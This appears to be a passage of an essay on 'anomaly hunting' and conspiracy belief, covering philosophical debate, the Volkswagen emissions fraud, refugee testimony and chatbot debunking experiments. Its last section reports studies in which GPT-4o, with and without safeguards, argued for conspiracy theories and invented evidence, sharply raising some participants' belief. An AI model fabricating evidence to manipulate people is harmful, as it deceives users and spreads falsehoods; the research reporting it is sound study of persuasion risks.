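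Taylor and Buenting, also particularists, think that evidence can be suspicious because it fits the official account too well. Such evidence, which they call *fortuitous data*, seems too good to be true and exists through luck that the account doesn't explain. One of their examples comes from the Watergate scandal. Another, which Dentith quotes, is the passport of one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. It survived the crash and the fireball in surprisingly good condition, and a passer-by found it and reported it to the authorities.

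Dentith replies that evidence that seems too lucky may just be lucky, and that the item alone can't show whether it was planted. A convenient find by the police in the 1970s, when officers planted evidence more often, deserves more suspicion than the same find today. To judge the passport, we would have to know how many other light objects survived the crash and landed in the street, and how often investigators have planted such things. Without that information, the idea of fortuitous data is dangerous. An anomaly hunter can call evidence errant if it doesn't fit the official account and fortuitous if it fits well, and so treat everything in the record as evidence of a plot.

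Boudry defends a moderate generalism, starting from the philosopher David Lewis's observation that an event usually leaves far more traces than anyone needs to work out that it happened. Carol Cleland, also a philosopher, points out that someone committing a perfect crime would have to remove the footprints, the fingerprints and the particles of skin, and that removing one of these leaves the others. A plot with many participants is even harder to hide. By the evening of 11 September 2001, the CIA director could tell the president that al-Qaeda was responsible, and every later line of evidence has confirmed it. Preparing the Twin Towers for demolition would have taken dozens or hundreds of people weeks or months, yet nobody who worked in the buildings noticed anything and nobody has confessed to taking part.

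The absence of evidence for a plot means little just after an event, when nobody has looked, but much more after thousands of motivated people have searched for years. Believers can then accept that the plot probably didn't exist, or they can claim that the investigators were part of it. But a plot that included the investigators would be bigger and should have left even more traces, which are also missing.

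Boudry also gives a recipe for making a conspiracy theory about any event. It follows the steps of anomaly hunting and adds a culprit, who can be anyone the event benefited. The recipe works even on conspiracies that have already been exposed. According to one theory, for example, Nixon was innocent and his enemies staged the Watergate break-in to remove him.

Boudry acknowledges that we only know about the conspiracies that failed to stay secret, so perfect ones might be common. He answers that even the American intelligence agencies and the Soviet secret police failed to hide some very embarrassing operations. This is some evidence that secrecy is hard, but we can't tell from it how many other operations stayed hidden.

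Part of the dispute is about the definition of "conspiracy theory". Dentith applies the term to any theory about a secret plot, while Boudry reserves it for those that can survive only by making the conspirators impossibly clever, and admits that this builds irrationality into the definition. Both accept that Watergate happened, and neither thinks that errant data alone show a theory to be true or false. They still disagree about how suspicious to be before looking at the evidence. Boudry's attitude makes sense for someone who hears a strange claim and has no time to investigate it, but an investigator with a specific lead has to judge the theory on its evidence, as the particularists recommend.

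### When confusion means that the story is false

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives advice that might seem to encourage anomaly hunting. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist* (Read the Sequences), he recalls a stranger in an internet chatroom who asked for advice about a friend with chest pains. The friend had called an ambulance, but the paramedics said it was nothing and left, and the pain was getting worse. Their leaving puzzled Yudkowsky, who had read that ambulance crews had to take everyone to hospital because their employers feared lawsuits. But doctors had always been right when they dismissed his own worries, so he replied that it must be nothing. The stranger later said the friend had made the whole thing up.

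Yudkowsky blames himself for ignoring the feeling that his explanation was "a little forced". He concludes that good reasoners are "more confused by fiction than by reality" and should treat confusion as a warning that either "your model is false or this story is wrong".

Confusion about a story can mean that the story is false or that the reader's expectation is wrong. It is good evidence against the story only if the expectation is reliable and a false story would be a likely explanation. Yudkowsky had a definite expectation about ambulance crews and a reason for it. He was also relying on a stranger's account of what a friend had said, in a place where people could easily make up stories. Most people have no such basis for predicting how a burning skyscraper will collapse, so their surprise at how the Twin Towers fell mainly reflects their lack of experience.

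A single example chosen because the story turned out to be false can't show how often confusion is a reliable sign of falsehood. Yudkowsky also didn't have to decide whether the friend was lying, because telling him to go to hospital at once would have been good advice if the story was true and harmless if it was not.

### A real fraud: Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the Volkswagen case, the surprise was a measurement that conflicted with the expectation set by a legal limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the on-road emissions of European diesel cars sold in the United States. The researchers proposed a budget of about $194,000 for this small project and received about $69,000, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team,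 who also says that serendipity played a major role.

The cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, as Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, the researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments, drove them along predefined routes, and took one nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested on rollers in the laboratory of California's air regulator, CARB. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times.

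The team published its report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), in May 2014. CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then began their own investigations and demanded an explanation. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained software designed to cheat, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The software recognised an official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, it turned the full emission controls on only during testing, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

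A high emissions reading alone could have come from a broken part, a steep hill or a faulty instrument. Cheating software explained why the same models emitted so much more on the road than in the laboratory. It also implied that investigators would find such software in the cars.

The cars were also a real example of Keeley's elusive neutrinos, since they ran clean whenever they were likely to be under inspection. More standard laboratory tests would only have produced more misleading evidence that they were clean. The researchers got past the deception by testing the cars where the software wasn't hiding their emissions. The researchers were also outsiders, which fits Dentith's objection to the physicist David Robert Grimes. Grimes modelled large conspiracies as being exposed when their members leak, but Dentith argues that in all three of Grimes's real examples, the people who exposed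 the secret had not been part of the plot.

Judging a car's emissions on the road also requires knowing what cars without cheating software emit there. ICCT (2014) assembled measurements from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, more than 140 hours of driving. For a later report, ICCT used expected engine behaviour and tests of other vehicles to set thresholds above which cheating software was likely or almost certain. Among European diesel cars from before official road tests began in 2017, 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages reached suspicious levels. These figures do not prove that each model contained illegal software, but they do show that comparison with ordinary cases can fail if many of those cases are fraudulent too. If most diesel cars have cheating software, a car that has it looks normal, and only knowledge of how an engine should behave without it can reveal the problem.

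### Honest people who contradict themselves

People who apply for asylum often have no evidence except their own account, so officials look for contradictions in it. *Untested assumptions* (Herlihy and Turner, 2015) cites a study in which this was the most common rule of thumb among members of the Swedish Migration Board. In Britain, the Home Office often gives perceived inconsistencies as grounds for refusal, according to *The texture of narrative dilemmas* (Abbas, von Werthern and colleagues, 2021). The practice relies on the assumption that honest people tell the same story each time.

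In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories*, Herlihy, Scragg and Turner (2002) tested this assumption with 27 Kosovan and 16 Bosnian refugees. Britain had already allowed them to stay under United Nations programmes for whole groups, so they had not needed to tell their stories to get asylum and had no obvious reason to lie. Herlihy interviewed them through an interpreter about one traumatic event and one non-traumatic event. She asked 15 set questions about each event, such as its date, and the refugees rated each detail as central or peripheral to the experience. She asked the same questions again 3 to 32 weeks later, when 39 people remained because four of the Bosnians had dropped out.

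The researchers counted the details that were changed or new in the second interview, and divided by the number of details in the first. All 39 people had discrepancies. The rate averaged 0.32, or about one discrepancy for every three original details, and ranged from 0.01 to 0.65 across individuals. Because new information counted as a discrepancy, this does not mean that people contradicted a third of what they had said. But some changes would have looked bad in an asylum case. One man first said of the military police that "we were slapped around", and later that "we were badly beaten".

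Refugees with severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress gave accounts with more discrepancies when the interviews were further apart (a correlation of 0.70). The other refugees showed no such relationship. The researchers had not predicted this and warn that it could be a chance result. If it is real, a slow asylum process makes severely traumatised honest applicants look less honest than other honest applicants. Peripheral details changed more than central ones, although the difference was not statistically significant in every analysis.

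Soldiers' memories change as well. An article from ISTSS, a society for the study of traumatic stress, describes research in which Gulf War veterans answered questions about 19 experiences one month after their return and again two years after it. Of the 59 veterans, 52 (88%) changed at least one answer, and 36% changed their answer about whether they had been in extreme personal danger. If the changes were independent, a chance of about 11% per question would be enough for 88% of people to change at least one answer.

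Such changes have many innocent causes. The Helen Bamber Foundation (2022), a British charity that works with refugees, reports that people may be asked about something directly in one interview but not in another, or may not realize that a fact matters. Some leave things out because they are ashamed, or because they suspect the British authorities of working with the government they fled. Herlihy and Turner describe a woman who changed the day she gave for a sexual assault. She had at first repeated the police record, which put it in the early hours of Tuesday, but she thought of it as happening when she left her house on Monday night.

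The refugee study had no comparison group of liars, so it shows that honest accounts differ, but not whether invented accounts differ more or in other ways. Herlihy and Turner call finding this out the next big challenge, and suggest comparing outright contradictions with details that people add later. If liars contradict themselves far more often, officials could still learn something from contradictions. But an applicant who has memorised an invented story might contradict it less often than an honest person remembering a real event. Until someone measures this, an official who finds a discrepancy doesn't know how much, if at all, it counts against the applicant.

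### Four criteria

An anomaly is good evidence of fabrication to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. *A specific rival explanation predicts it.* Cheating software predicts clean laboratory tests and dirty roads. "The applicant is lying" doesn't predict that a date will change between interviews, and a careful liar would try to keep it the same.
2. *Someone knows how often such details occur in genuine cases.* The comparison cases must really be genuine, and someone must have searched them as thoroughly as the suspicious one. A third of the details in an honest account may change, so an official who expects none to change will suspect everybody.
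3. *The rival explanation passes a test on new evidence.* The test has to be one that it could fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a later suggestion of Keeley's that applies here: if a diligent search finds nothing, and similar searches in similar cases have succeeded, the theory becomes less credible.
4. *Independent evidence confirms it.* The evidence should come from a source that the suspected forger does not control, as the road measurements did. Boudry notes that in real conspiracies separate lines of evidence usually lead to the same people, whereas theories about Kennedy's death still disagree about who ordered it.

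The first two conditions determine whether the detail is evidence of fabrication at all, because they concern the likelihood ratio. The other two matter because fabrication may be rare and because a long search will turn up something odd even if nothing was fabricated. An anomaly that meets only the first two is a reason to investigate, but usually not yet to accuse anyone. The regulators had the Volkswagen measurements for more than a year before the EPA formally accused the company.

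Asylum officials can rarely meet the last two conditions, because governments that torture people do not publish records of it. They can still ask the applicant about a discrepancy before treating it as a lie. The woman who changed the day of the assault had a good explanation, which the researcher learned by discussing the inconsistency with her.

Applying the criteria strictly would also miss some frauds, especially those with few participants and few surviving traces. An anomaly that fails the criteria doesn't change how credible the official account is, and that account may be weak for other reasons. In the first weeks after the Watergate break-in, suspicion of the White House would have failed the fourth condition, but the reporters were right to keep investigating.

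## What studies of conspiracy believers show

Most descriptions of anomaly hunting come from its critics, who choose their own examples, but psychologists have studied larger samples of people who believe conspiracy theories. In public arguments, believers attack the official account more often than they support their own, and they do somewhat worse on some tests of reasoning about chance. It is much less clear whether odd details made them believe in the first place. Conspiracy belief is also associated with distrust of the authorities and with needs such as feeling secure or thinking well of one's own group.

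### Arguments about 9/11

Wood and Douglas (2013), in *What about building 7?*, studied how people argue about the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the comment sections of news websites. Building 7, a third skyscraper at the World Trade Center, collapsed that day after fires and structural damage. According to *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews*, conspiracy theorists commonly claim that explosives planted in advance brought it down.

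The researchers searched ABC News, CNN, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail* for articles from the second half of 2011, around the tenth anniversary of the 9/11 attacks. They collected 2,174 comments by 1,156 people, leaving out any that consisted only of insults, links, copied text or remarks about the discussion itself. Of these comments, 1,459 favoured a conspiracy and 715 opposed one.

For each comment, the researchers recorded whether the writer supported their own explanation, attacked the opposing one, or stated what had happened. A single comment could do all three. Writing that residue in the wreckage was consistent with controlled demolition counted as supporting one's own explanation, and writing that an airliner would have left more wreckage at the Pentagon counted as attacking the opposing one.

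| | Comments favouring a conspiracy | Comments opposing one |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the other explanation | 64% | 44% |
| Support their own explanation | 31% | 56% |
| State what happened | 52% | 19% |
| Express mistrust | 10.6% | 1.4% |

The third row surprised the researchers, who had expected believers to care more about rejecting the official account than about any particular alternative. But many believers wrote "inside job" as a slogan and gave little support for it. Many others argued that the official story was impossible and that there must therefore have been a conspiracy. Anomaly hunters make the same inference when they conclude that a faulty account must be fabricated. One commenter, without offering an alternative explanation, asked whether a new book covered how Building 7 had "imploded from fire", how a single passport had turned up intact, and why fighter jets had been sent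 far away.

Opponents of the conspiracy theories had less need to say what had happened, because the article above their comment often already did. This also weakens the main result, because anyone who disagrees with an article has to attack what it says, however they came to disagree. Wood and Douglas assume that people mostly use arguments they would find convincing themselves, but they acknowledge that commenters may adapt to their audience and that many took their arguments from websites and documentaries. They also did not count anomalies. Their category of attacks covers any objection to the other side, such as that so many conspirators could never keep a secret.

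### Coin tosses, paintings and combined events

Seeing patterns in noise differs from anomaly hunting, but both involve underestimating what chance can produce. The first of five online studies in *Connecting the dots* (van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio, 2017) showed 264 Americans the results of 100 random coin tosses, in groups of ten. The first group, HTHHHHHHTH, happened to be symmetrical. Participants rated each group, and then the whole sequence, from "completely random" to "completely determined".

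People who saw the tosses as less random believed more strongly in well-known conspiracy theories, with a correlation of 0.37. The correlation was 0.44 for theories about the energy drink Red Bull that researchers had invented for such studies. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in belief that goes with variation in perceived randomness, 14% and 19% respectively.

In another of the studies, people who saw patterns in Jackson Pollock's chaotic abstract paintings tended to believe well-known conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.36). Among people who looked at Victor Vasarely's regular designs instead, seeing patterns was not related to conspiracy belief. Conspiracy belief therefore seems to be linked to seeing patterns that aren't there, rather than to noticing patterns in general.

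To test whether seeing patterns causes belief in conspiracy theories, the researchers asked some people to look for patterns in the coin tosses and told others that the tosses were random. The first group saw more of a pattern but did not believe these theories more strongly. A statistical analysis suggested an indirect effect through pattern perception, but the researchers accept that they can't draw conclusions about cause without a direct effect.

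They also tested the opposite direction in their last study, in which 228 people read an article that either encouraged or discouraged suspicion of the US government. The suspicious version described mass surveillance by the National Security Agency and inconsistencies in the official accounts of 9/11. Its readers agreed more strongly that world events are connected, and they believed slightly more in conspiracy theories on unrelated subjects such as the moon landings (2.64 against 2.36 on a five-point scale). Belief in the Red Bull theories did not change. Reading about anomalies in one event might therefore make people more suspicious of others. But the article also described real government surveillance, so the experiment can't show whether that or the inconsistencies made the difference.

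Other studies have had mixed results. Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit found no relationship between conspiracy belief and judgements of randomness. Van Prooijen and colleagues suggest that this was because some of the sequences were obviously not random and many of the participants were students. Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, found that people who more often reported objects in images of pure noise also believed more in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, then tested 723 people with a method that separates the ability to detect real patterns from a general readiness to report them. Seeing illusory patterns was clearly related to paranormal belief, but its relationship to conspiracy belief was less clear and depended on the base rate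 of real patterns.

A second group of experiments concerns the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Brotherton and French (2014), in *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy*, gave 91 members of the public in London 24 short stories. In one, Patrick, who tests drugs for a pharmaceutical company, discovers that a common one is linked to heart disease. Participants estimated the chance that a computer failure destroyed his data, the chance that he was taken off the project, and the chance of both. Anyone who rated both together as more likely than either one committed the fallacy.

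The correlation between the number of errors and conspiracy belief was 0.37. The half of the sample with stronger beliefs averaged 9.7 errors and the other half 6.6, so errors were common in both. In a second study, of 95 psychology students, the correlation was 0.29. Believers also made more errors on neutral stories, such as one about whether it was a warm day and people were sitting in a pub's beer garden, which suggests a general weakness in judging probabilities. However, PsyPost's *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction* (2021) describes a study by Wabnegger and colleagues in which the errors were tied to subjects related to people's worldviews. Those researchers could not tell whether the errors led to the beliefs or the reverse.

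Brotherton and French suggest that a story linking two events makes the pair seem more probable. In their example, the open umbrella and the shooting in Dallas seem to belong together once someone says the umbrella was the signal for the shooting. This is plausible, but their participants only rated probabilities in invented stories and were not asked what they concluded from an unexplained detail of a real event.

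Salvi, Mielicki and colleagues (2025) argue that conspiracy belief is also linked to confidence that people's reasoning often doesn't justify. They base this on two studies of problem solving, reported in *Exploring Meta-Reasoning Propositional Confidence in Conspiratorial Beliefs and Socio-Cognitive Polarization*.

### Do believers accept theories that contradict each other?

People who care mainly about rejecting official accounts might accept several rival accounts at once, even incompatible ones. Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) reported in *Dead and alive* that people do this. Among 137 people, those who believed more strongly that Princess Diana had faked her death also believed more strongly that she was murdered. A second study, with 102 people, had a similar result for the theories that Osama bin Laden was dead before American forces raided his compound and that he was still alive.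 Many academics and journalists repeated the finding as evidence that conspiracy theorists don't notice blatant contradictions.

In *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, Hagen (2018) objects that a positive correlation does not require anyone to believe both theories. The claim that Diana faked her death averaged only 1.52 on a seven-point scale, so even an answer of 2 was above average.

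Ratings of two incompatible theories can be positively correlated even if nobody agrees with both. Suppose 100 people rate the theories that someone was murdered and that the same person faked their death, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eighty accept the official account and give both theories a 1. Ten give the murder theory a 4 and the faked-death theory a 2, and the last ten do the reverse. The correlation between the ratings is 0.52 across all 100 people, but −1 among the twenty who doubt the official account.

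Hagen also points out that rating two incompatible theories as plausible is not a contradiction. He quotes the philosopher Lee Basham's example of someone who has lost their keys and thinks they are probably in the front door or the kitchen. This person strongly suspects each place but does not believe the keys are in both. In the bin Laden study, the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for how strongly people believed the authorities were covering something up. People who suspect a cover-up can reasonably give every unofficial theory a better chance than other people do.

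Hagen thinks much of the evidence for conspiracy theories about Kennedy and 9/11 is good, so he is not a neutral critic. But researchers who consider most conspiracy theories harmful later tested the same objection and largely confirmed it. *Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies with 7,641 participants in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, who were also asked whether they accepted the official account. Across all participants, the average correlation between belief in contradictory theories was 0.40. Among people who rejected the official account it was −0.13, and −0.25 for theories that required the same person to be both dead and alive.

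Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, however, tended to agree both that it was not happening and that it was happening without human influence (a correlation of 0.33). A few individuals also endorsed both claims in other contradictory pairs. But the original correlation came mostly from people who disbelieved both theories.

### Faulty inference, distrust and motives

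Three main explanations of conspiracy belief remain. People may draw bad inferences from the evidence, distrust the institutions that supply it, or hold the belief because it meets a psychological need.

The coin-toss and conjunction experiments support the faulty-inference explanation only indirectly. If people underestimate how much coincidence chance produces, we would expect them to also underestimate how many odd details a real event contains. *Psychometric assessment of the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale* reports that conspiracy theories are especially compelling when the official account seems inadequate, as we would expect if people were reacting to gaps in it.

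Distrust can produce the same beliefs without any error in reasoning. If someone thinks governments often stage events, the same odd detail should leave them more suspicious than other people. They may have a reason for thinking so. *Health conspiracy theories* lists the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, among the causes of mistrust behind health conspiracy beliefs. Hagen argues that participants asked about the invented Red Bull theories know nothing about the case, so they can only judge it by how often they think such things happen.

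A 2026 study, *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, asked people about both verified and unverified conspiracies, which helps to separate suspicion from reasoning. People who believed more of one kind also believed more of the other, with a correlation of 0.70. General knowledge, scientific reasoning and a habit of reflecting before answering were associated with less belief in unverified conspiracies, but not with more belief in verified ones. General knowledge had a correlation of only −0.20 with belief in unverified conspiracies. A general readiness to suspect conspiracies therefore seems to matter more than reasoning ability, although people who were better at telling the two kinds apart scored higher on the reasoning tests. They also trusted experts more.

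The largest body of evidence on motives comes from *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 279 studies with 137,406 participants. It grouped motives into epistemic, such as wanting certainty; existential, such as wanting security; and social, such as wanting to think well of oneself or one's group. Their average correlations with conspiracy belief were 0.14, 0.16 and 0.16 respectively, and did not differ significantly. Each corresponds to less than 3% of the variation in belief, and the relationships were weaker in experiments than in surveys.

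Results differ widely between the studies behind these averages. Biddlestone and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found correlations of 0.34 with collective narcissism, a defensive need to have one's group recognised, and 0.39 with seeing the world as dangerous. Their epistemic category also includes thinking styles and cognitive ability, so it combines the desire for an answer with difficulty finding one. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show whether motives matter more than faulty inference. The three explanations are compatible. For example, distrust may lead someone to search for anomalies that they then misjudge.

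### Whether explaining the details should help

If someone believes a conspiracy theory because of faulty inferences from particular details, a good explanation of those details should weaken the belief. The explanation has to address the details the person relies on. Someone convinced by the fall of Building 7 has little reason to change their mind when they learn why there was so little wreckage at the Pentagon. A person with a general habit of anomaly hunting may move on to another detail, so showing them how many oddities turn up in events that everyone accepts as real should work better than explaining the oddities one at a time.

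If distrust is the main cause, an explanation's effect should depend on who gives it. If government engineers published a convincing account of why Building 7 collapsed, a trusting reader might think they had a 90% chance of producing one if fire brought the building down, but only a 10% chance if they were covering up a demolition. For that reader, the account is nine times as probable if there was no demolition. A distrustful reader might accept the 90% figure but think a cover-up would produce an equally convincing account 80% of the time. The ratio is then only about 1.1, and the account hardly changes their mind. An explanation that this reader can check, or one from a source they already trust, should be more persuasive. So should evidence that the institution has been honest in other cases.

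Predictions based on motives are more varied. Someone who holds a belief as part of their group's identity might concede every detail and still keep it, or find new reasons for it. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that conspiracy theories may appeal less to people who can meet their needs in other ways. For someone who mainly wants certainty, a clear explanation of the odd details might be one of those ways.

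To test these predictions, researchers would have to ask believers for their reasons, respond to those reasons, and measure the belief again, preferably months later as well. Until recently this was hard to do with many people because each believer has different reasons, but a chatbot can respond to each person individually. If belief fell and stayed down, the details could hardly have been mere excuses for a belief held for other reasons, though distrust might still have made them look suspicious.

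## How conversations with chatbots weaken or strengthen conspiracy beliefs

A chatbot that responds to a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory usually weakens the belief, and in one study the effect lasted at least two months. The effect seems to come mainly from evidence about the person's specific claims. But a chatbot instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory can strengthen belief by about as much, using mostly true statements.

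### The debunking dialogue

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had failed because the evidence was too weak or didn't address each person's reasons. They therefore built their experiments around a *debunking dialogue*, which has five steps:

1. The participant names a conspiracy theory they find credible and explains why.
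2. They describe the evidence, events or experiences that persuaded them.
3. A language model restates the theory in one sentence, and the participant rates it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
4. The model receives the participant's own words and rating, along with instructions to persuade them that the theory is unsupported. They talk for three rounds.
5. The participant rates the same sentence again.

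A control group talks with the model about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The researchers need this group because they only keep people whose starting rating is 50 or above, and some of those ratings would fall anyway.

The 2024 experiments involved 2,190 conspiracy believers, whose belief fell by an average of 20%, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false. A later re-analysis found that belief fell 17.0 points more than in the control group in one experiment and 12.8 points more in the other.

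People's beliefs therefore seem to depend on the details they cite, but these results don't show why the conversations worked. Participants might have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, or warmed to a patient listener.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. Their two experiments had 2,193 American participants in total. The first used OpenAI's GPT-4 and the second used the much newer GPT-5.2.

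| Experiment | Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief | Share moving from above 50 to below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 points | 16.5% |
| 1 | Just-the-Facts | Told the model to inform people, not to persuade them | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| 1 | Concise | Told the model to keep its replies short | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| 1 | Overt | Warned people that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 14.8% |
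| 1 | Adversarial | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| 1 | Abstracted Summary | Left people's evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 | 19.0% |
| 1 | Belief-First Rating | Took the first rating before people described their evidence | 10.3 | 20.3% |
| 1 | No Facts | Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| 2 | Baseline | Nothing | 14.6 | 23.1% |
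| 2 | Single Message | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| 2 | Control | Replaced the topic with an unrelated one | 1.4 | 1.5% |

In the first experiment, only the No Facts version differed clearly from the baseline. Its instructions banned counter-evidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations, but the model still had to clearly present the theory as false. It used stories and appeals to feeling instead, such as telling someone who believed that the Illuminati control the world how hard it would be to organise a potluck dinner for thousands of guests. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

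The No Facts version kept most of the other features that might have explained the effect. Participants read the same description of a neutral AI, had the same number of rounds, and talked to a chatbot that was about as friendly as in the baseline. If they had been deferring to a machine or responding to its warmth, their belief should have fallen about as far as in the baseline. Some of the 3.8-point fall may have been drift, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group.

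The instruction removed reasoning and references to sources as well as facts, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. The other comparisons could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the baseline effect, so friendliness or a neutral framing might still help a little. The researchers estimated that each of the other six versions had at least a 97% chance of having kept at least half of the effect. The single message kept an estimated 79%, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from a relevant answer and less from the back-and-forth.

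The dialogues worked even on people who distrusted AI, though less well. When the researchers combined their data with data from the 2024 experiments, belief fell 10.7 points more than in the control groups among people with low trust in AI, and 17.4 points more among those with high trust. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues also worked when people thought they were talking to a human.

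The conversations also weakened belief in theories that participants called very important to their view of the world. In the second experiment, belief in these theories fell by 9.8 points relative to the control group, compared with 14.7 points for less important ones, though that difference could be due to chance. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports that the method works even on theories rooted in centuries of prejudice. However, most of this evidence comes from people who take online surveys, who may not include the most committed believers.

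### The odd detail or the whole theory

A participant's rating could fall even if they still believed in the plot. Suppose someone thinks the US government arranged the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they rate the claim that the collapse of Building 7 proves it. After reading how fire weakened the building, they might lower their rating because they no longer accept that argument, but remain just as sure that the government was responsible.

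In the Abstracted Summary version, the researchers tested for this by telling the summarising model to leave out specific evidence, so that participants rated only the broad claim. Belief fell by 13.3 points, slightly more than in the baseline, so people seem to have become less confident in the theory itself. But the test is weaker than it looks, because the standard instructions already told the model to focus on the basic assertion rather than the evidence, and the two versions may often have produced similar sentences.

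Few people gave up the theory completely. Even in the most successful version, more than three quarters of those who started above 50 ended at 50 or higher. This could be reasonable for someone who relied on five odd details and heard good explanations of two. The researchers didn't ask participants to rate each detail, so we don't know which ones people stopped finding suspicious.

How far belief fell also depended on the theory. Across both experiments, it fell by an average of 20.6 points for the claim that the moon landings were a hoax and 17.5 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job. Belief barely changed among 17 people whose theories concerned MKUltra, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments. Belief should fall less when the facts partly support it, but 17 people are too few to show that this was the reason.

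### When the event is only days old

A model arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on years of work by investigators explaining the odd details. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run just after two shootings, before investigators had explained much. The first began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The second began six days after the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when investigators had released somewhat more information.

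The researchers analysed data from 472 people with conspiratorial views about the Trump shooting and 1,042 with conspiratorial views about the Kirk killing. Some had a debunking dialogue with one of Google's Gemini models, some read a fact-checked list of 15 facts, and the rest discussed cats and dogs. Participants' belief in their own theory fell 7.0 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the unrelated chat in the Trump experiment, and 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. Relative to the variation in ratings, these effects were at most half the size of the 2024 effects.

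Reading a list lowered belief by only about one point more than talking about pets, perhaps because the lists often left out the details that worried people. The dialogue lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the lists and 6.5 points more than the conversations about pets.

Because so little was known about the Trump gunman, the model relied less on facts and reasoning than it did in conversations about older theories, and more on the need for caution when information is missing. In one conversation it distinguished "the absence of complete transparency" from a deliberate cover-up, a distinction anomaly hunters fail to make. But the researchers didn't vary the model's strategy, so we can't tell whether this argument is what changed people's minds. The dialogue didn't increase trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because an official explanation barely existed yet.

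Instructing a model to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, as these experiments did, is risky a few days after an event, when nobody can be sure that there was no conspiracy. In the first weeks after the Watergate break-in, a chatbot with the same instructions would have argued against a correct suspicion. Costello and colleagues hope that debunking would fail against a real conspiracy when evidence of it is available, but early on there may not be any. The Just-the-Facts instructions seem safer because they call for an accurate account of the evidence, and they worked just as well on older theories. The model also needs accurate information about the event. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, its replies denied that he had been killed.

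### Arguing for the conspiracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared debunking with *bunking*, in which a model argues for a conspiracy theory. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, rated it between 25 and 75, and then talked to a model randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

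The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, a difference in size that could be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary public version, and bunking raised belief by 11.9 points while debunking lowered it by 12.9. The standard safeguards made almost no difference, as the model still tried to promote the conspiracy in 97% of the bunking conversations. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

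Debunking and bunking changed belief by similar amounts on average, but the changes were distributed differently. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while bunking moved only 7% that far. Bunking more often produced a small rise, as if it had persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it. In exploratory analyses, bunking also raised belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered, and debunking lowered it.

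A correction reversed the increase in belief. The researchers told people in the bunking group that the model had probably misled them, and a second chatbot then went through the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who believed in the spraying ended at 10%. But the correction came immediately, from a chatbot with access to the whole earlier conversation. Someone who reads the same false claims at home is unlikely to get a similar correction.

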